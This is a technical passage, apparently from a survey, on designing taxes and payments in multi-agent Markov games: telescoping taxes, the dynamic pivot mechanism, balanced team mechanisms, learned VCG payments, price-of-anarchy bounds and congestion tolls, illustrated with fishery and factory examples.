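A planner who controlled all the agents would face a single-agent decision problem. With finitely many states and actions, such a problem has a joint policy $\pi^*$ that is optimal from every state. As in a one-round game, no agent can gain by changing its policy alone, so $\pi^*$ is an equilibrium from every state, including states that the agents reach only by mistake.

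Chen, Zhang and Doan (2022), in *Convergence and Price of Anarchy Guarantees of the Softmax Policy Gradient*, treat games with shared rewards as a special case of Markov potential games. In a Markov potential game, when one agent changes its policy, its expected discounted total reward changes by the same amount as the expected discounted total of a potential common to all agents. In the shared-reward case, this potential is social welfare.

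In the fishing example, an agent receives the other's period-two reward, which is 2 lower if the agent took fish. The planner charges for the harm when it occurs, so it doesn't have to predict it. But when both agents leave the fish, the planner pays them 8 in total, as much as the fish are worth. With $n$ agents, the payments equal $n-1$ times total welfare.

### Baselines that the agent can influence

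In a one-round game, the planner can reduce these payments by subtracting any amount that depends only on the other agents' actions. The natural extension to several rounds, subtracting an amount that also depends on the current state, is risky because an agent's earlier actions helped produce that state.

The failed tax on current harm is an example. It is equivalent to paying an agent the others' rewards and subtracting what they would have received in the same state if the agent had played its baseline action. In period two of the fishing example, the agent's action doesn't affect the others' rewards, so the planner subtracts what it pays. The agent receives 2 and loses 2 if it took fish earlier, and receives 4 and loses 4 if it left them. The agent nets zero either way, so the subtraction removes its incentive to leave fish.

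A badly chosen baseline can even encourage harm. Take the factory that gains 5 from operating while its smoke costs a laundry 3. Suppose it can operate only in period two, when the laundry would earn 4 in clean air. In period one, neither earns anything, but the factory can drive the laundry out of business at no cost to itself. Welfare is highest, at 5 + 1 = 6, if the laundry stays and the factory operates. If the laundry is gone, welfare is 5.

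Without a tax, the factory earns 5 in period two whether or not the laundry is still there, so it has no reason to drive the laundry out. With a tax on current harm, the factory pays 3 in period two if the laundry is still there and nothing if it isn't. Driving the laundry out therefore raises the factory's after-tax profit in that period from 2 to 5.

Charging the factory for the laundry's lost continuation value does not solve this problem if the period-two tax stays the same. The laundry would have earned only 1 next to an operating factory, so the period-one tax is 1. The factory still earns more by driving the laundry out (4) than by leaving it alone (2).

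### A baseline that cancels over time

The planner can avoid both failures by adding back, one step earlier, whatever state-dependent amount it is going to subtract. Let $V_{-i}(s)$ be the highest expected discounted total that the others could reach from state $s$ if agent $i$ always played a baseline action. When the joint action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$, charge agent $i$

$$p_i=V_{-i}(s)-\sum_{j\neq i}r_j(s,a)-\gamma V_{-i}(s').$$

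The agent receives the others' current rewards, loses their optimal value in the current state and gains their discounted optimal value in the next state. Over the whole game, the terms for every state after the initial one cancel, since the planner adds each at one step and subtracts it at the next:

$$\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\big[\gamma V_{-i}(s_{t+1})-V_{-i}(s_t)\big]=-V_{-i}(s_0).$$

This sum telescopes, so agent $i$'s taxed total is social welfare minus $V_{-i}(s_0)$, and the agent has no influence on the initial state. The same calculation works from any later state, because once the agents are in that state, they cannot change its value. The optimal joint policy therefore remains an equilibrium from every state.

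In the fishing example, let leaving be the baseline action. If one agent leaves, the other does best by taking, which earns it 3 + 2 = 5, so $V_{-i}(s_0)=5$. In period two, $V_{-i}$ is the other agent's reward, so the tax is zero. The table shows the tax in period one.

| Choices | Taxes | Totals after tax |
|---|---|---|
| Both leave | 1 and 1 | 3 and 3 |
| One takes, the other leaves | 3 and 0 | 2 and 2 |
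| Both take | 2 and 2 | 1 and 1 |

Taking fish always raises an agent's tax by 2, as it should. Each agent pays 1 even when both behave optimally, because each would be better off fishing alone.

Let the factory's baseline be to stay idle in both periods. The laundry's optimal value at the start is then 4. If the factory drives the laundry out, it pays a tax of 4 in period one and nothing later, which leaves it with 1. If it doesn't, it pays nothing in period one and 3 in period two, which leaves it with 2. The factory is therefore better off by 1 if it leaves the laundry in business, which equals the difference in welfare. The period-one tax has to be 4, even though the laundry loses only 1, because driving the laundry out also lets the factory avoid the period-two tax of 3.

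The cancellation works for any bounded function of the state that is zero once the game ends. A convenient alternative to $V_{-i}$ is the total that the others would receive if everyone, including agent $i$, followed the optimal joint policy. The expected tax is then zero at every step as long as the agents follow that policy. In the fishing example, nobody pays when both leave, and a lone taker pays 2.

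### The same cancellation in reward shaping

Reinforcement learning researchers use telescoping sums to speed up learning. An agent that learns to play soccer and is rewarded only for goals struggles to work out which earlier moves helped. With potential-based reward shaping, the designer picks a function $\Phi$ of the state, such as closeness to the goal, and adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for each step from state $s$ to state $s'$. This $\Phi$ differs from the potential function of a potential game, which depends on the agents' actions or policies.

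Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that such additions never change a single agent's optimal policies. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) extends this to Markov games in which each agent $i$ has its own function $\Phi_i$, with value zero in terminal states. The shaped game has the same Nash equilibria as the original. The paper also proves a converse, that any state-based addition of a different form changes the equilibria for some choice of rewards and transitions. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko had published the first result, that the equilibria stay the same, in 2011.

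The dynamic tax therefore has two parts. The first pays each agent the others' rewards, which changes the equilibria, as the tax is meant to do. The second is potential-based shaping with $\Phi_i=V_{-i}$, which changes only the size and timing of the payments and preserves the equilibria of the shared-reward game. In the fishing example, the shaping moves the charge for taking from period two to period one, so a learner gets the feedback right after the action that caused the harm.

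If the planner adds the other agent's continuation value in period one, it must subtract that value in period two. Suppose it instead pays the agent the other's actual reward in period two without subtracting anything. Taking the fish now would then cost an agent 4 in taxes, twice the harm to the other. If the fish were worth 4.5 instead of 3, taking it would be efficient, but the double charge would lead agents to leave it.

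The agents also have to discount the future at the same rate as the planner. If the planner does not discount and charges 2 for taking, an agent with a discount factor below 1/2 takes anyway, because it gives too little weight to its own later loss.

### Private information and the dynamic pivot mechanism

*The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism* (Bergemann and Välimäki, 2010) studies a version of this tax for agents who learn private information over time. In every period, a planner asks all agents to report their current private states and then makes a decision, such as who may use a machine. As in Clarke's one-round scheme, the planner picks the decision that is best according to the reports.

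Let $o^*$ be that decision, and let $o^{-i}$ be the one the planner would have made without agent $i$. Let $v_j(o)$ be agent $j$'s current value for decision $o$, and let $\bar V_{-i}(o)$ be the others' highest expected continuation value after $o$ if agent $i$ is absent from then on. Agent $i$ pays

$$p_i=\sum_{j\neq i}\big[v_j(o^{-i})-v_j(o^*)\big]+\gamma\big[\bar V_{-i}(o^{-i})-\bar V_{-i}(o^*)\big].$$

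The sum is the harm to the others in the current period, and the last term is the harm to their future. The two terms with $o^{-i}$ add up to the others' optimal value in the current state, so this is the expected value of the telescoping tax.

Suppose three jobs worth 10, 6 and 3 are waiting for a machine that can do one job per period, and the discount factor is 0.9. The most valuable job goes first. This delays the other two by one period, which reduces their combined value from 6 + 0.9 × 3 = 8.7 to 0.9 × 8.7 = 7.83, so the owner of the first job pays the difference, 0.87. The owner of the second job pays 0.3 for delaying the third, and the owner of the third pays nothing.

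A second-price auction in every period would charge the first winner 6, as if the losing job could never run. The owner of the most valuable job would then prefer to bid low and wait, because winning first would earn it 4, while winning in the second period at a price of 3 would earn it a discounted profit of 6.3. Under the dynamic price, the owner earns 9.13 by going first and 8.73 by waiting, so it has no reason to lie.

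Prices can also include the value of information. Suppose several firms compete for a licence in every period and learn what it is worth to them only by using it. The winner pays $(1-\gamma)$ times the others' optimal value, and the losers pay nothing. Suppose one of the two losers would certainly earn 0.5 per period, and the other would either always earn 0 or always earn 1, with equal odds. Without the winner, the planner would let the uncertain firm try the licence for one period and then give it to the better of the two. With $\gamma=0.9$, the price is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.725, although neither firm expects to earn more than 0.5 in the current period.

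Bergemann and Välimäki prove that truthful reporting is optimal after every history and for every current state of the other agents, provided the others report truthfully. This guarantee is weaker than the one in Clarke's one-round scheme, where truth-telling is best even if others lie. An agent may also regret a report when new information arrives.

Each agent's expected payoff is what its presence adds to social welfare from that point on. This is at least what it would get by leaving, so agents are willing to stay after every history. Payments to the planner are never negative, so the planner always breaks even or makes a surplus. The planner also doesn't need to commit to any payments beyond the current period.

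Other payment schedules create the same incentives, since an agent cares only about the discounted total. The planner could, for example, collect a large bond at the start. Bergemann and Välimäki therefore also require that agents who can no longer affect any decision neither pay nor receive anything. If agents' preferences can vary enough, the dynamic pivot mechanism is the only efficient scheme that meets this requirement and guarantees truthfulness and participation after every history.

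The proof assumes that everyone knows how private states change over time and determine rewards. Each agent's private information must concern only its own rewards and must evolve independently of the others' information. The proof therefore does not cover a fishery where one fisher has private knowledge of the shared stock, because the stock also affects what the others will earn. Philippe Jehiel and Benny Moldovanu showed in 2001 that, even in one-round settings, no payments can in general secure the efficient decision when each agent has several independent pieces of information that affect other agents' values.

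### Payments that balance in every period

Athey and Segal (2013), in *An Efficient Dynamic Mechanism*, start from the scheme that pays every agent the others' rewards, which they call the team mechanism. It makes truthful reporting optimal if each agent's private information affects only its own rewards, but it requires a large amount of outside money. Their balanced team mechanism removes the need for outside money by having the agents pay one another.

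In this mechanism, an agent's report triggers a payment equal to the change it causes in the others' expected current and future rewards. Suppose a factory privately learns whether operating would earn it 5 or 1 in each of the next two periods. The two cases are equally likely. Smoke costs the laundry 3 per period, so the factory should operate only if it would earn 5. Before the report, the laundry expects to lose 3 in total. If the factory reports 5, the expected loss rises to 6 and the factory pays the laundry 3. If it reports 1, the expected loss falls to zero and the laundry pays the factory 3. The factory learns nothing new in the second period, so neither pays the other then.

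The factory does best by telling the truth. If operating would earn it 5 per period, a truthful report leaves it with 10 − 3 = 7 and a lie leaves it with 3. If operating would earn it 1, a truthful report leaves it with 3 and a lie leaves it with 2 − 3 = −1. The payment is zero on average if the factory is truthful. In general, an agent that funds someone else's payment cannot change the expected size of that payment by misreporting, so balancing the budget doesn't distort anyone's incentives. This requires that no agent's private information directly affects the distribution of another's.

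The laundry ends up with a loss of 3 whatever the factory reports, so it would refuse to take part if refusing spared it the smoke. Athey and Segal can guarantee participation only if the agents are patient and their private states keep changing, so that today's state has little influence on the distant future. But Bergemann and Välimäki note that the balanced team mechanism allows for hidden actions as well as hidden information.

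Athey and Segal use perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which an agent's best report depends on its beliefs about the other agents. In response, Csóka (2021) proposes an alternative designed to be more robust in *A Robust Efficient Dynamic Mechanism*. A mechanism can also balance its budget when the problem is inducing effort. *Achieving Efficiency in Dynamic Contribution Games* studies a group project that pays off only once members' cumulative effort reaches a threshold. Its mechanism makes efficient effort an equilibrium in policies that depend only on the current state, and it can be adapted to the extraction of a common resource.

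### Learning the payments from data

A planner who doesn't know the rewards or transition probabilities has to estimate them. It is hard to estimate the optimal value the others could get without agent $i$. *Learning Dynamic Mechanisms in Unknown Environments* (2022) points out that the planner never carries out the policy that would achieve this value, because agent $i$ is always there. For example, if one firm holds a licence in every period, the planner never sees how well the others would have used it. With $n$ agents, the planner has to learn $n+1$ optimal policies, one for the full group and one for each group that leaves out a single agent.

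The paper's algorithm first explores to collect data on how decisions affect rewards and states. It then uses these data to compute a policy and the corresponding Clarke payments. According to the paper, this is the first reinforcement learning method that provably recovers an efficient dynamic mechanism without prior knowledge of the environment.

Exploration can cause large losses, because the seller has to make poor decisions to see what happens. *Pessimism meets VCG* (2022) instead shows how to learn a mechanism from an existing record of past decisions. The learned mechanism is asymptotically efficient, truthful and acceptable to all participants, so welfare losses and gains from lying vanish as the record grows. With a finite record, some agents may still gain slightly by lying.

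If the seller keeps learning while the mechanism is in use, it learns from the bids. *Online Learning for Dynamic Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism in Unknown Environments* (2025) extends the dynamic pivot approach to this case, and notes that the bidders' strategy affects both the seller's allocation policy and the payments. The seller therefore has to consider whether bidders could gain by distorting what it learns.

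In all three papers, a central seller learns and makes the decisions, while the agents only report. None of the papers shows that agents who learn their own policies under these payments would reach the optimum.

### Wrong values and hidden states

The optimal values are hard to compute because doing so requires solving the whole planning problem. How much an error in them matters depends on whether the planner also pays each agent the other agents' actual rewards.

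Suppose the planner in the fishing example estimates the future harm of taking at 0.5 when it is actually 2. If it only charges 0.5 in period one, an agent gains 3 − 2 − 0.5 = 0.5 by taking, so both agents take. Under the full telescoping tax, the agent also receives the other's actual reward in period two, minus the planner's estimate of it. This costs a taker the remaining 1.5, for a total of 2. Errors in the estimated values therefore change when agents pay, and possibly how much they pay overall, but not their incentives. The planner can revise its estimates during play as long as it subtracts the same number that it added one step earlier.

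This correction works only for agents that care about later payments and stay until the end. An agent that leaves after period one has paid only 0.5.

Even a perfect tax can't make agents respond to a state they cannot see. Suppose the fish stock is equally likely to be scarce or abundant, and taking fish lowers later rewards only when the stock is scarce. Agents that could see the stock would take in abundant years and leave in scarce ones, and each would earn 5.5 on average. Agents that cannot see it face an expected tax of 1. They always take and earn 5 each, which is the best they can do without seeing the stock.

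If the planner can see the stock and announces the tax before the agents choose, they can infer from a tax of 2 or 0 which kind of year it is and earn the full 5.5. If the planner can't see the stock either, it can still pay each agent the others' rewards as they arrive, but it can't charge the right amount in advance.

### Inferior equilibria remain

The dynamic tax makes the optimal joint policy an equilibrium, but as in one-round games, it may not be the only one. Suppose the fish stock recovers only if both agents leave it alone in period one. If it recovers, each agent receives 5 in period two, and otherwise both receive nothing in that period. This is a stag hunt spread over two periods. Total welfare is 10 if both leave the stock alone, 3 if only one does and 6 if both take. Both agents taking is still an equilibrium under the tax.

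Chen and colleagues study agents that use policy gradient, which shifts the probabilities of actions to raise the agent's expected total reward. They assume that every agent sees the state and that every state has a positive chance of occurring. In a Markov potential game, if the agents take small enough steps and their policies converge, they reach a Nash equilibrium, but not necessarily the optimal one. In the example, leaving is better under the tax only if the other agent leaves with probability above 0.3. If both agents start below that level, policy gradient leads them to take the fish every time.

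## Sequential games in which equilibria can be bounded or steered

The dynamic tax makes the optimal joint policy an equilibrium of any Markov game, but worse equilibria may remain. For some classes of Markov game, researchers have bounded how bad any equilibrium can be, ruled out bad equilibria, or shown that a planner can lead agents to a chosen outcome. Most of these results are for games in which one agent has a limited effect on the states that other agents face.

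### Smooth Markov games

Chen and colleagues extend the price of anarchy and the smoothness inequality from actions to policies. Let $V^i_\pi(s)$ be agent $i$'s expected discounted total reward from state $s$ under joint policy $\pi$, and let $V_\pi(s)$ be the sum over all agents. The price of anarchy of an equilibrium policy is the highest sum that any joint policy can achieve, divided by the sum at the equilibrium. (Chen and colleagues use the inverse ratio.)

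A Markov game is $(\alpha,\beta)$-smooth if, for every state $s$ and every pair of joint policies $\pi$ and $\pi^*$,

$$\sum_i V^i_{\pi_i^*,\pi_{-i}}(s)\;\ge\;\alpha V_{\pi^*}(s)-\beta V_\pi(s).$$

The left-hand side adds up what each agent would earn if it alone switched to its part of $\pi^*$. At an equilibrium no agent gains from such a switch, so the same rearrangement as in one-round games shows that the price of anarchy is at most $(1+\beta)/\alpha$.

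The sums include the rewards the agents maximise, with any taxes counted. If the planner pays every agent the others' rewards, each agent's total equals social welfare, so the bound applies to welfare directly. Other taxes can change the ratio by adding money to the sums or removing it.

It is hard to check this inequality, because it involves total rewards over the whole game for every pair of policies. Chen and colleagues therefore look for conditions on one-step rewards and on transitions that together imply it. Let $r^i_\pi(s)$ be agent $i$'s expected current reward in state $s$ under $\pi$, and $r_\pi(s)$ the sum over agents. The rewards are $(\lambda,\mu)$-smooth if, for every state and every pair of policies,

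$$\lambda\,r_{\pi^*}(s)\;\le\;\sum_i r^i_{\pi_i^*,\pi_{-i}}(s)\;\le\;\mu\,r_\pi(s).$$

For the transitions, let $M_\pi(s,s')$ be the expected discounted number of visits to state $s'$ when the agents start in $s$ and follow $\pi$. The transitions are $(\kappa,\nu)$-smooth if a switch by any one agent $i$ leaves

$$M_{\pi_i^*,\pi_{-i}}\;\ge\;\kappa M_{\pi^*}-\nu M_\pi$$

for every pair of states. Chen and colleagues actually state a stricter condition that also covers negative rewards, but their proof needs only this version if rewards are nonnegative.

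An agent's total reward is the number of visits to each state multiplied by its reward there. Applying the transition condition and then the two halves of the reward condition gives

$$\sum_i V^i_{\pi_i^*,\pi_{-i}}\;\ge\;(\kappa M_{\pi^*}-\nu M_\pi)\sum_i r^i_{\pi_i^*,\pi_{-i}}\;\ge\;\kappa\lambda V_{\pi^*}-\mu\nu V_\pi,$$

so the game is smooth with $\alpha=\kappa\lambda$ and $\beta=\mu\nu$.

Few games meet both conditions with useful constants. The reward condition implies that every joint policy, whether or not it is an equilibrium, earns at least $\lambda/\mu$ of the best possible reward in each state, so serious losses can come only from visiting the wrong states.

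The transition condition limits those losses, but it fails when agents have to act together to reach a good state. In the fishery where the stock recovers only if both agents leave it alone, one agent that switches from taking to leaving on its own never brings about the recovery. The left-hand side for the recovered state and $M_\pi$ are then both zero, while $M_{\pi^*}$ is positive. So $\kappa$ must be zero, and the two conditions give no bound.

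### What policy gradient reaches

In a Markov potential game, policy gradient with small steps leads to an equilibrium if the policies converge. To guarantee progress in finite time, Chen and colleagues add a penalty that keeps every action's probability away from zero. They prove that with this penalty, the agents come within $\varepsilon$ of an equilibrium after on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ steps. At that point, no agent could gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing its policy.

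The constants in the bound are large. Suppose two agents, each with two actions, share a reward between 0 and 1 in a game with two states and a discount factor of 0.9. Total rewards can then reach 10, and for $\varepsilon=0.1$ the bound is at least 10 billion steps. This is a worst-case figure, and the proof assumes that the agents know their exact gradients.

The welfare of the equilibrium is a separate matter. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Markov Games with Decoupled Dynamics*, give an example that shows how learners with identical interests can get stuck. (The lead author is not the Zhang who wrote on steering.) Two agents each choose A or B in the first of three stages. An agent that chooses A is in position X for both later stages, and one that chooses B is in position Y. In the second stage, the shared reward is 2 if the agents are in the same position and 0 otherwise. In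 the third, it equals the number of agents in Y. The total shared reward is then:

| | Other agent chooses A | Other agent chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent chooses A | 2 | 1 |
| Agent chooses B | 1 | 4 |

A tax can't align these agents any further, because they already receive the same reward. But if both choose A, either one would lower the reward from 2 to 1 by switching alone. An agent does better with B only if the other chooses B with probability above 1/4. If both start below that level, the slope of expected welfare points away from the optimum. Policy gradient follows that slope, so both become more likely to choose A, and they settle on half the optimal welfare.

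Chen and colleagues prove a welfare bound for one learning process. In each round, every agent works out an improved policy against the others' current policies, but only the agent with the largest gain adopts its new policy. If the game is smooth, all but a limited number of the resulting policies have welfare near or above the smoothness bound. The agents don't learn independently, because someone has to compare their gains and tell the others not to change.

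Their experiments used a coordination game in which two, three or five agents share a reward for being in the same local state. Among the methods that store a separate probability for each state and action, natural policy gradient reached the highest welfare overall, the process with one update at a time came second, and ordinary policy gradient came last. Natural policy gradient changes an action's probability exponentially with its advantage over the agent's average. The learning rule therefore affected welfare even though the agents' rewards were identical.

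In practice, an estimated tax will align the agents only approximately. Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Markov α-Potential Games*, study games where, whenever one agent changes its policy, the change in a common function matches that agent's gain to within $\alpha$. Any joint policy that maximises this function is an approximate equilibrium, in which no agent can gain more than $\alpha$ by changing its policy. Guo and colleagues bound $\alpha$ for slightly perturbed team games. A game with small errors in the tax is a perturbed team game, so its social optimum is nearly an equilibrium, though bad equilibria can remain.

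### When each agent controls only its own state

Smoothness is easier to verify if no agent can change another's state. Zhang and colleagues assume that each agent's next state depends only on its own current state and action, and that each agent chooses its actions based only on its own state. Rewards may still depend on all the agents. A team of drones fits this description if each drone controls its own position and the value of a position depends on where the others are.

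Let $r_i(s,a)$ be agent $i$'s reward and $v(s,a)$ social welfare at one stage of a game with $H$ stages. The game is smooth if, at every stage and for all pairs of states and actions $(s,a)$ and $(s^*,a^*)$,

$$\sum_i\big[r_i(s,a)-r_i(s_i^*,s_{-i},a_i^*,a_{-i})\big]\;\le\;(1+\mu)\,v(s,a)-\lambda\,v(s^*,a^*).$$

Zhang and colleagues prove that the price of anarchy is then at most $(1+\mu)/\lambda$, measured against the best joint policy in which each agent responds only to its own state.

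To see why a check at every stage is enough, draw one history of the game from an equilibrium and another, independently, from the optimum. Now suppose agent $i$ alone switches to its optimal policy. Its own states and actions follow the same distribution as in the second history, and everyone else's follow the same distribution as in the first, because agent $i$ cannot affect them. We can therefore combine agent $i$'s part of the second history with the others' parts of the first. Averaging the inequality over such pairs and adding up the stages gives

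$$0\;\le\;(1+\mu)\,W(\text{equilibrium})-\lambda\,W(\text{optimum}),$$

since no agent gains by switching from an equilibrium. In a shared fishery the argument fails, because an agent that takes less fish changes the stock that the others encounter later.

The price of anarchy can be higher in the whole game than in any single stage. In the example with positions X and Y, if agents don't randomise, every equilibrium of each later stage is optimal, but the whole game has an equilibrium with half the optimal welfare. In that equilibrium both agents are in X during the third stage, which would not be an equilibrium if they could choose their positions again. The price of anarchy of a stage doesn't cover this case because it applies only to the stage's equilibria, whereas the smoothness inequality applies to all play. If agents may randomise, the price of anarchy is at most 2 in each stage but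 16/7 (about 2.29) in the whole game.

### A tax on current harm can be enough

Agents' rewards and welfare are separate terms in the inequality, so it also applies to taxed rewards. Suppose the planner gives each agent its difference reward at every stage, with withdrawal as the baseline. This reward is current welfare minus welfare without the agent. The agent cannot affect the others' states or actions, so it cannot affect the amount the planner subtracts. A change in its policy therefore changes its total taxed reward by exactly as much as it changes total welfare.

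The planner does not have to estimate continuation values here, because an agent's current move can matter later only through the agent's own future position, and the agent will receive the corresponding difference rewards when it gets there.

As before, the baseline must not depend on a state that the agent can influence. If a drone covers whichever site it hovers over and the baseline is to hover in place, its difference reward is zero everywhere, so it has no reason to fly to a better site.

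If agents' contributions overlap in the way Vetta's theorem requires, difference rewards satisfy the stage inequality with $\lambda=\mu=1$, so every equilibrium has at least half the optimal welfare. Zhang and colleagues analyse the price of anarchy in a game of this type, where agents move around to cover as many rewards as possible. They do this for a shared reward, marginal contributions and a utility-sharing rule.

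They also give a learning algorithm for potential games with separate states. Each agent estimates the value of each of its actions, averaged over what the others do, and moves its policy part of the way towards the action that looks best. Moving all the way can fail. In the game with A and B, if one agent plays A and the other plays B, each one's best response is to switch to the other's current action, so they would swap actions forever and earn 1 each time.

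With $n$ agents, the number of samples needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of an equilibrium is, up to constants and logarithms, at most

$$\frac{n^4H^7}{c^6\varepsilon^4}+\Big(\frac{n\,m\,k\,H^2}{c\,\varepsilon}\Big)^2.$$

Here $m$ is the largest number of states any agent has, and $k$ is the largest number of actions. Whatever policy an agent follows, it is in each of its states with probability at least $c$ at every stage.

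The bound grows polynomially with the number of agents, although the number of joint states grows exponentially. It is still far too large to be practical. An agent with ten states has $c\le 0.1$, so for two agents, ten stages and $\varepsilon=0.1$ the first term alone is about $1.6\times 10^{18}$. The algorithm converged in simulations of the covering game.

In one-round congestion games, linear programs can compute the taxes with the best worst-case guarantee. For Markov games, Chen and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues measure how smooth a game already is or compare a few standard reward rules, but they do not optimize the taxes in this way. A similar program looks possible when agents control separate states, because the stage inequality is linear in the agents' rewards. However, it would have one constraint for every pair of joint states and actions.

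### Congestion that unfolds over time

In some sequential games with a very large population, the strongest guarantee holds again: every taxed equilibrium is optimal. Dan Calderone and Shankar Sastry introduced the model in 2017 in *Markov decision process routing games*. Each agent moves through a network of states with random transitions, rather than choosing a route once. For example, a taxi driver can't choose where the next passenger wants to go.

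Li, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Tolling for Constraint Satisfaction in Markov Decision Process Congestion Games*, set out the potential argument. Let $y_t(s,a)$ be the share of the population that is in state $s$ at time $t$ and takes action $a$. Each of these agents receives a reward $\ell_{tsa}(y_t(s,a))$, which falls as more agents make the same choice. The potential function adds up the integrals of these rewards:

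$$F(y)=\sum_{t,s,a}\int_0^{y_t(s,a)}\ell_{tsa}(v)\,dv.$$

Unlike in ordinary traffic, $y$ must respect the transitions, so the share of agents in a state at time $t+1$ must equal the share that moves there as a result of the choices at time $t$. These constraints are linear, so maximising $F$ is a concave problem.

Each constraint has a Lagrange multiplier, which measures how much the maximum would rise if slightly more of the population were in that state. Let $V_t(s)$ be the multiplier for state $s$ at time $t$. At a maximum,

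$$\ell_{tsa}\big(y_t(s,a)\big)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{t+1}(s')\;\le\;V_t(s),$$

with equality for every action in use. The left-hand side is an agent's current reward plus its expected continuation value, so agents use only actions with the highest total. The maximum is therefore an equilibrium, and because $F$ is strictly concave, it is the only one.

A marginal-cost toll now works as it does on roads. If agents pay $-y\,\ell'(y)$ each time they take an action, the taxed reward is the derivative of $y\,\ell(y)$, and the potential becomes social welfare. If $y\,\ell(y)$ is concave for every action, every equilibrium is optimal.

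For example, suppose drivers first choose whether to head for the city centre or the suburbs. A driver who heads for the centre gets there with probability 0.8 and otherwise ends up in the suburbs. A driver in the suburbs earns 1, and a driver in the centre earns $2-2u$ when a share $u$ of all drivers is there. Without a toll, 62.5% of drivers head for the centre, 50% get there, and everyone earns 1. A toll of $2u$ in the centre lowers the share who head there to 31.25% and the share who get there to 25%. Average earnings, not counting toll payments, rise to 1.125, the maximum. The planner charges the toll only on arrival, but drivers take it into account when they set out.

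The toll can omit effects on the future because the model assumes that crowding does not change anyone's transition probabilities. On real roads it often does, since heavy traffic delays drivers and changes where they are at the next step. The shares of agents in each state would then no longer follow linear constraints, and the proof would fail.

Some lasting effects still fit the model if they enter through rewards. Li and colleagues allow rewards to depend on the whole pattern of choices, including earlier ones. A planner can then include later harm in Sandholm's price, which charges an action for the harm it does to everyone at the current pattern of play. Suppose a share $x$ of a large population takes fish worth 3 today, and everyone's reward tomorrow is $4-4x$. The price of taking fish is 4, for the harm done tomorrow. This is more than the fish are worth, so nobody takes any. With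 this price, welfare is the game's potential function, so every equilibrium is optimal if welfare is concave.

The same reasoning applies to mean-field games, in which each agent responds to the distribution of a very large population, if the population affects rewards but not transitions. Li and colleagues describe their model as closely related to mean-field games with a potential function.

Li and colleagues also describe how a population could learn to reach equilibrium. In round $k$, a fraction $2/(k+1)$ of the agents switches to the policy that would have earned the most under the previous round's rewards, and the rest keep their current policies. This is the Frank–Wolfe method, a standard algorithm for concave problems, so play converges to the equilibrium. By round 99 only 2% of agents switch, which prevents the overshooting that large learning steps can cause.

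A planner can use tolls for purposes other than efficiency. Li and colleagues maximise $F$ subject to an extra constraint, such as a minimum number of drivers in central Seattle, and use the multiplier on that constraint as the toll or subsidy. In the example above, a cap of 20% on the share of drivers in the centre requires a fixed toll of 0.6. The resulting equilibrium satisfies the constraint but need not maximise welfare. If the planner doesn't know the rewards, it can adjust the toll repeatedly, as Li, Yu and Miguel (2019) propose in *Adaptive Constraint Satisfaction for Markov Decision Process Congestion Games*. Convergence depends on how close the population is to equilibrium when the planner observes it.

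### Learning payments in linear-quadratic games

When a few agents share a state, the shape of their costs can make the equilibrium unique. In a linear-quadratic game, the next state is linear in the current state and everyone's actions, and each agent's cost is quadratic in its effort and in the distance between the state and its own target.

*Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies payments that are linear in the shared state and the agent's own action, plus a constant. Such payments are flexible enough because the slope of a quadratic cost is linear. For example, an agent with cost $u^2$ chooses $u=0$, but a subsidy of 2 per unit changes the cost to $u^2-2u$, and the agent chooses $u=1$. Given full information, the paper describes all payments of this form that make the planner's preferred outcome the only equilibrium and add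 up to zero over the agents and the season. The planner can use the constants to balance the budget without changing anyone's incentives.

When the planner does not know the agents' preferences, it learns them over many seasons. Each season it estimates the preferences from past behaviour, computes the right payments for those estimates, and adds a small random change to the payments. These changes shrink over time but keep the data informative. In a simulation with three countries that pollute two bodies of water, a planner that made no random changes stopped learning while its estimates were much less accurate than those of a planner that did.

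Let $d$ be the number of variables that describe the state and $K$ the number of seasons. With the best rate of experimentation, the bound on how far the planner's cost exceeds its minimum on average falls roughly like $K^{-1/(2d+1)}$, and the bound on the average budget imbalance falls roughly like $K^{-1/(4d+2)}$. With two state variables, halving the first bound takes 32 times as many seasons, and halving the second takes 1,024 times as many.

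The theorem has several important assumptions:

- The planner knows how actions change the state, and every agent can influence all parts of it.
- Without payments, the game has exactly one equilibrium from every starting state.
- Starting states stay within fixed limits, and errors in the planner's observations average out to zero.
- Agents play the exact equilibrium every season, and commit to all their actions at its start instead of reacting to what happens.

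Agents therefore do not learn in this model, and they do not behave strategically to mislead the planner about their preferences.

The planner also minimises a cost it chooses itself, which need not be the agents' total cost. In the simulation, it gives a weight of 1 to deviations in each of the two bodies of water, but the countries' own weights add up to 1.5 for the first and 1.6 for the second. To use the agents' total cost, the planner would have to know the preferences it is trying to learn.

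### Payments that leave no one worse off

Balanced payments can still harm some agents, who may then refuse to take part. Yan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization Under Individual Rationality in Noncooperative Dynamical Systems*, design payments that always add up to zero and leave every agent at least as well off as in the untaxed equilibrium. The "dynamical system" is the process by which agents in a single game continuously change their actions, each in the direction that raises its own current payoff. It is not a Markov game, so it has no continuation values.

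In one of their examples, two agents choose numbers $x_1$ and $x_2$, with payoffs

$$f_1=-(x_1-4)^2-x_2^2+2x_1x_2,\qquad f_2=-(x_2-4)^2-2x_1x_2.$$

The untaxed equilibrium is $(4,0)$, with payoffs of 0 and −16. The sum of the payoffs is highest at $(4,2)$, where they are 12 and −20. Moving there raises the total by 8 but lowers the second agent's payoff by 4. If the first agent pays the second 8, both end up 4 better off than at the untaxed equilibrium.

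In general, Yan and colleagues compensate every agent for the change in its payoff and then divide the gain in total welfare in any proportions the planner chooses. This fixes how much each agent receives at the target. Each agent's payment must also change with its action at a rate that makes the target an equilibrium. When welfare is the sum of payoffs, this rate equals the agent's marginal effect on the others. At $(4,2)$, a small increase in $x_2$ raises the first agent's payoff at a rate of 4, so the second agent needs a subsidy of 4 per unit. This is Pigou's rule, with a lump sum added to share the gains.

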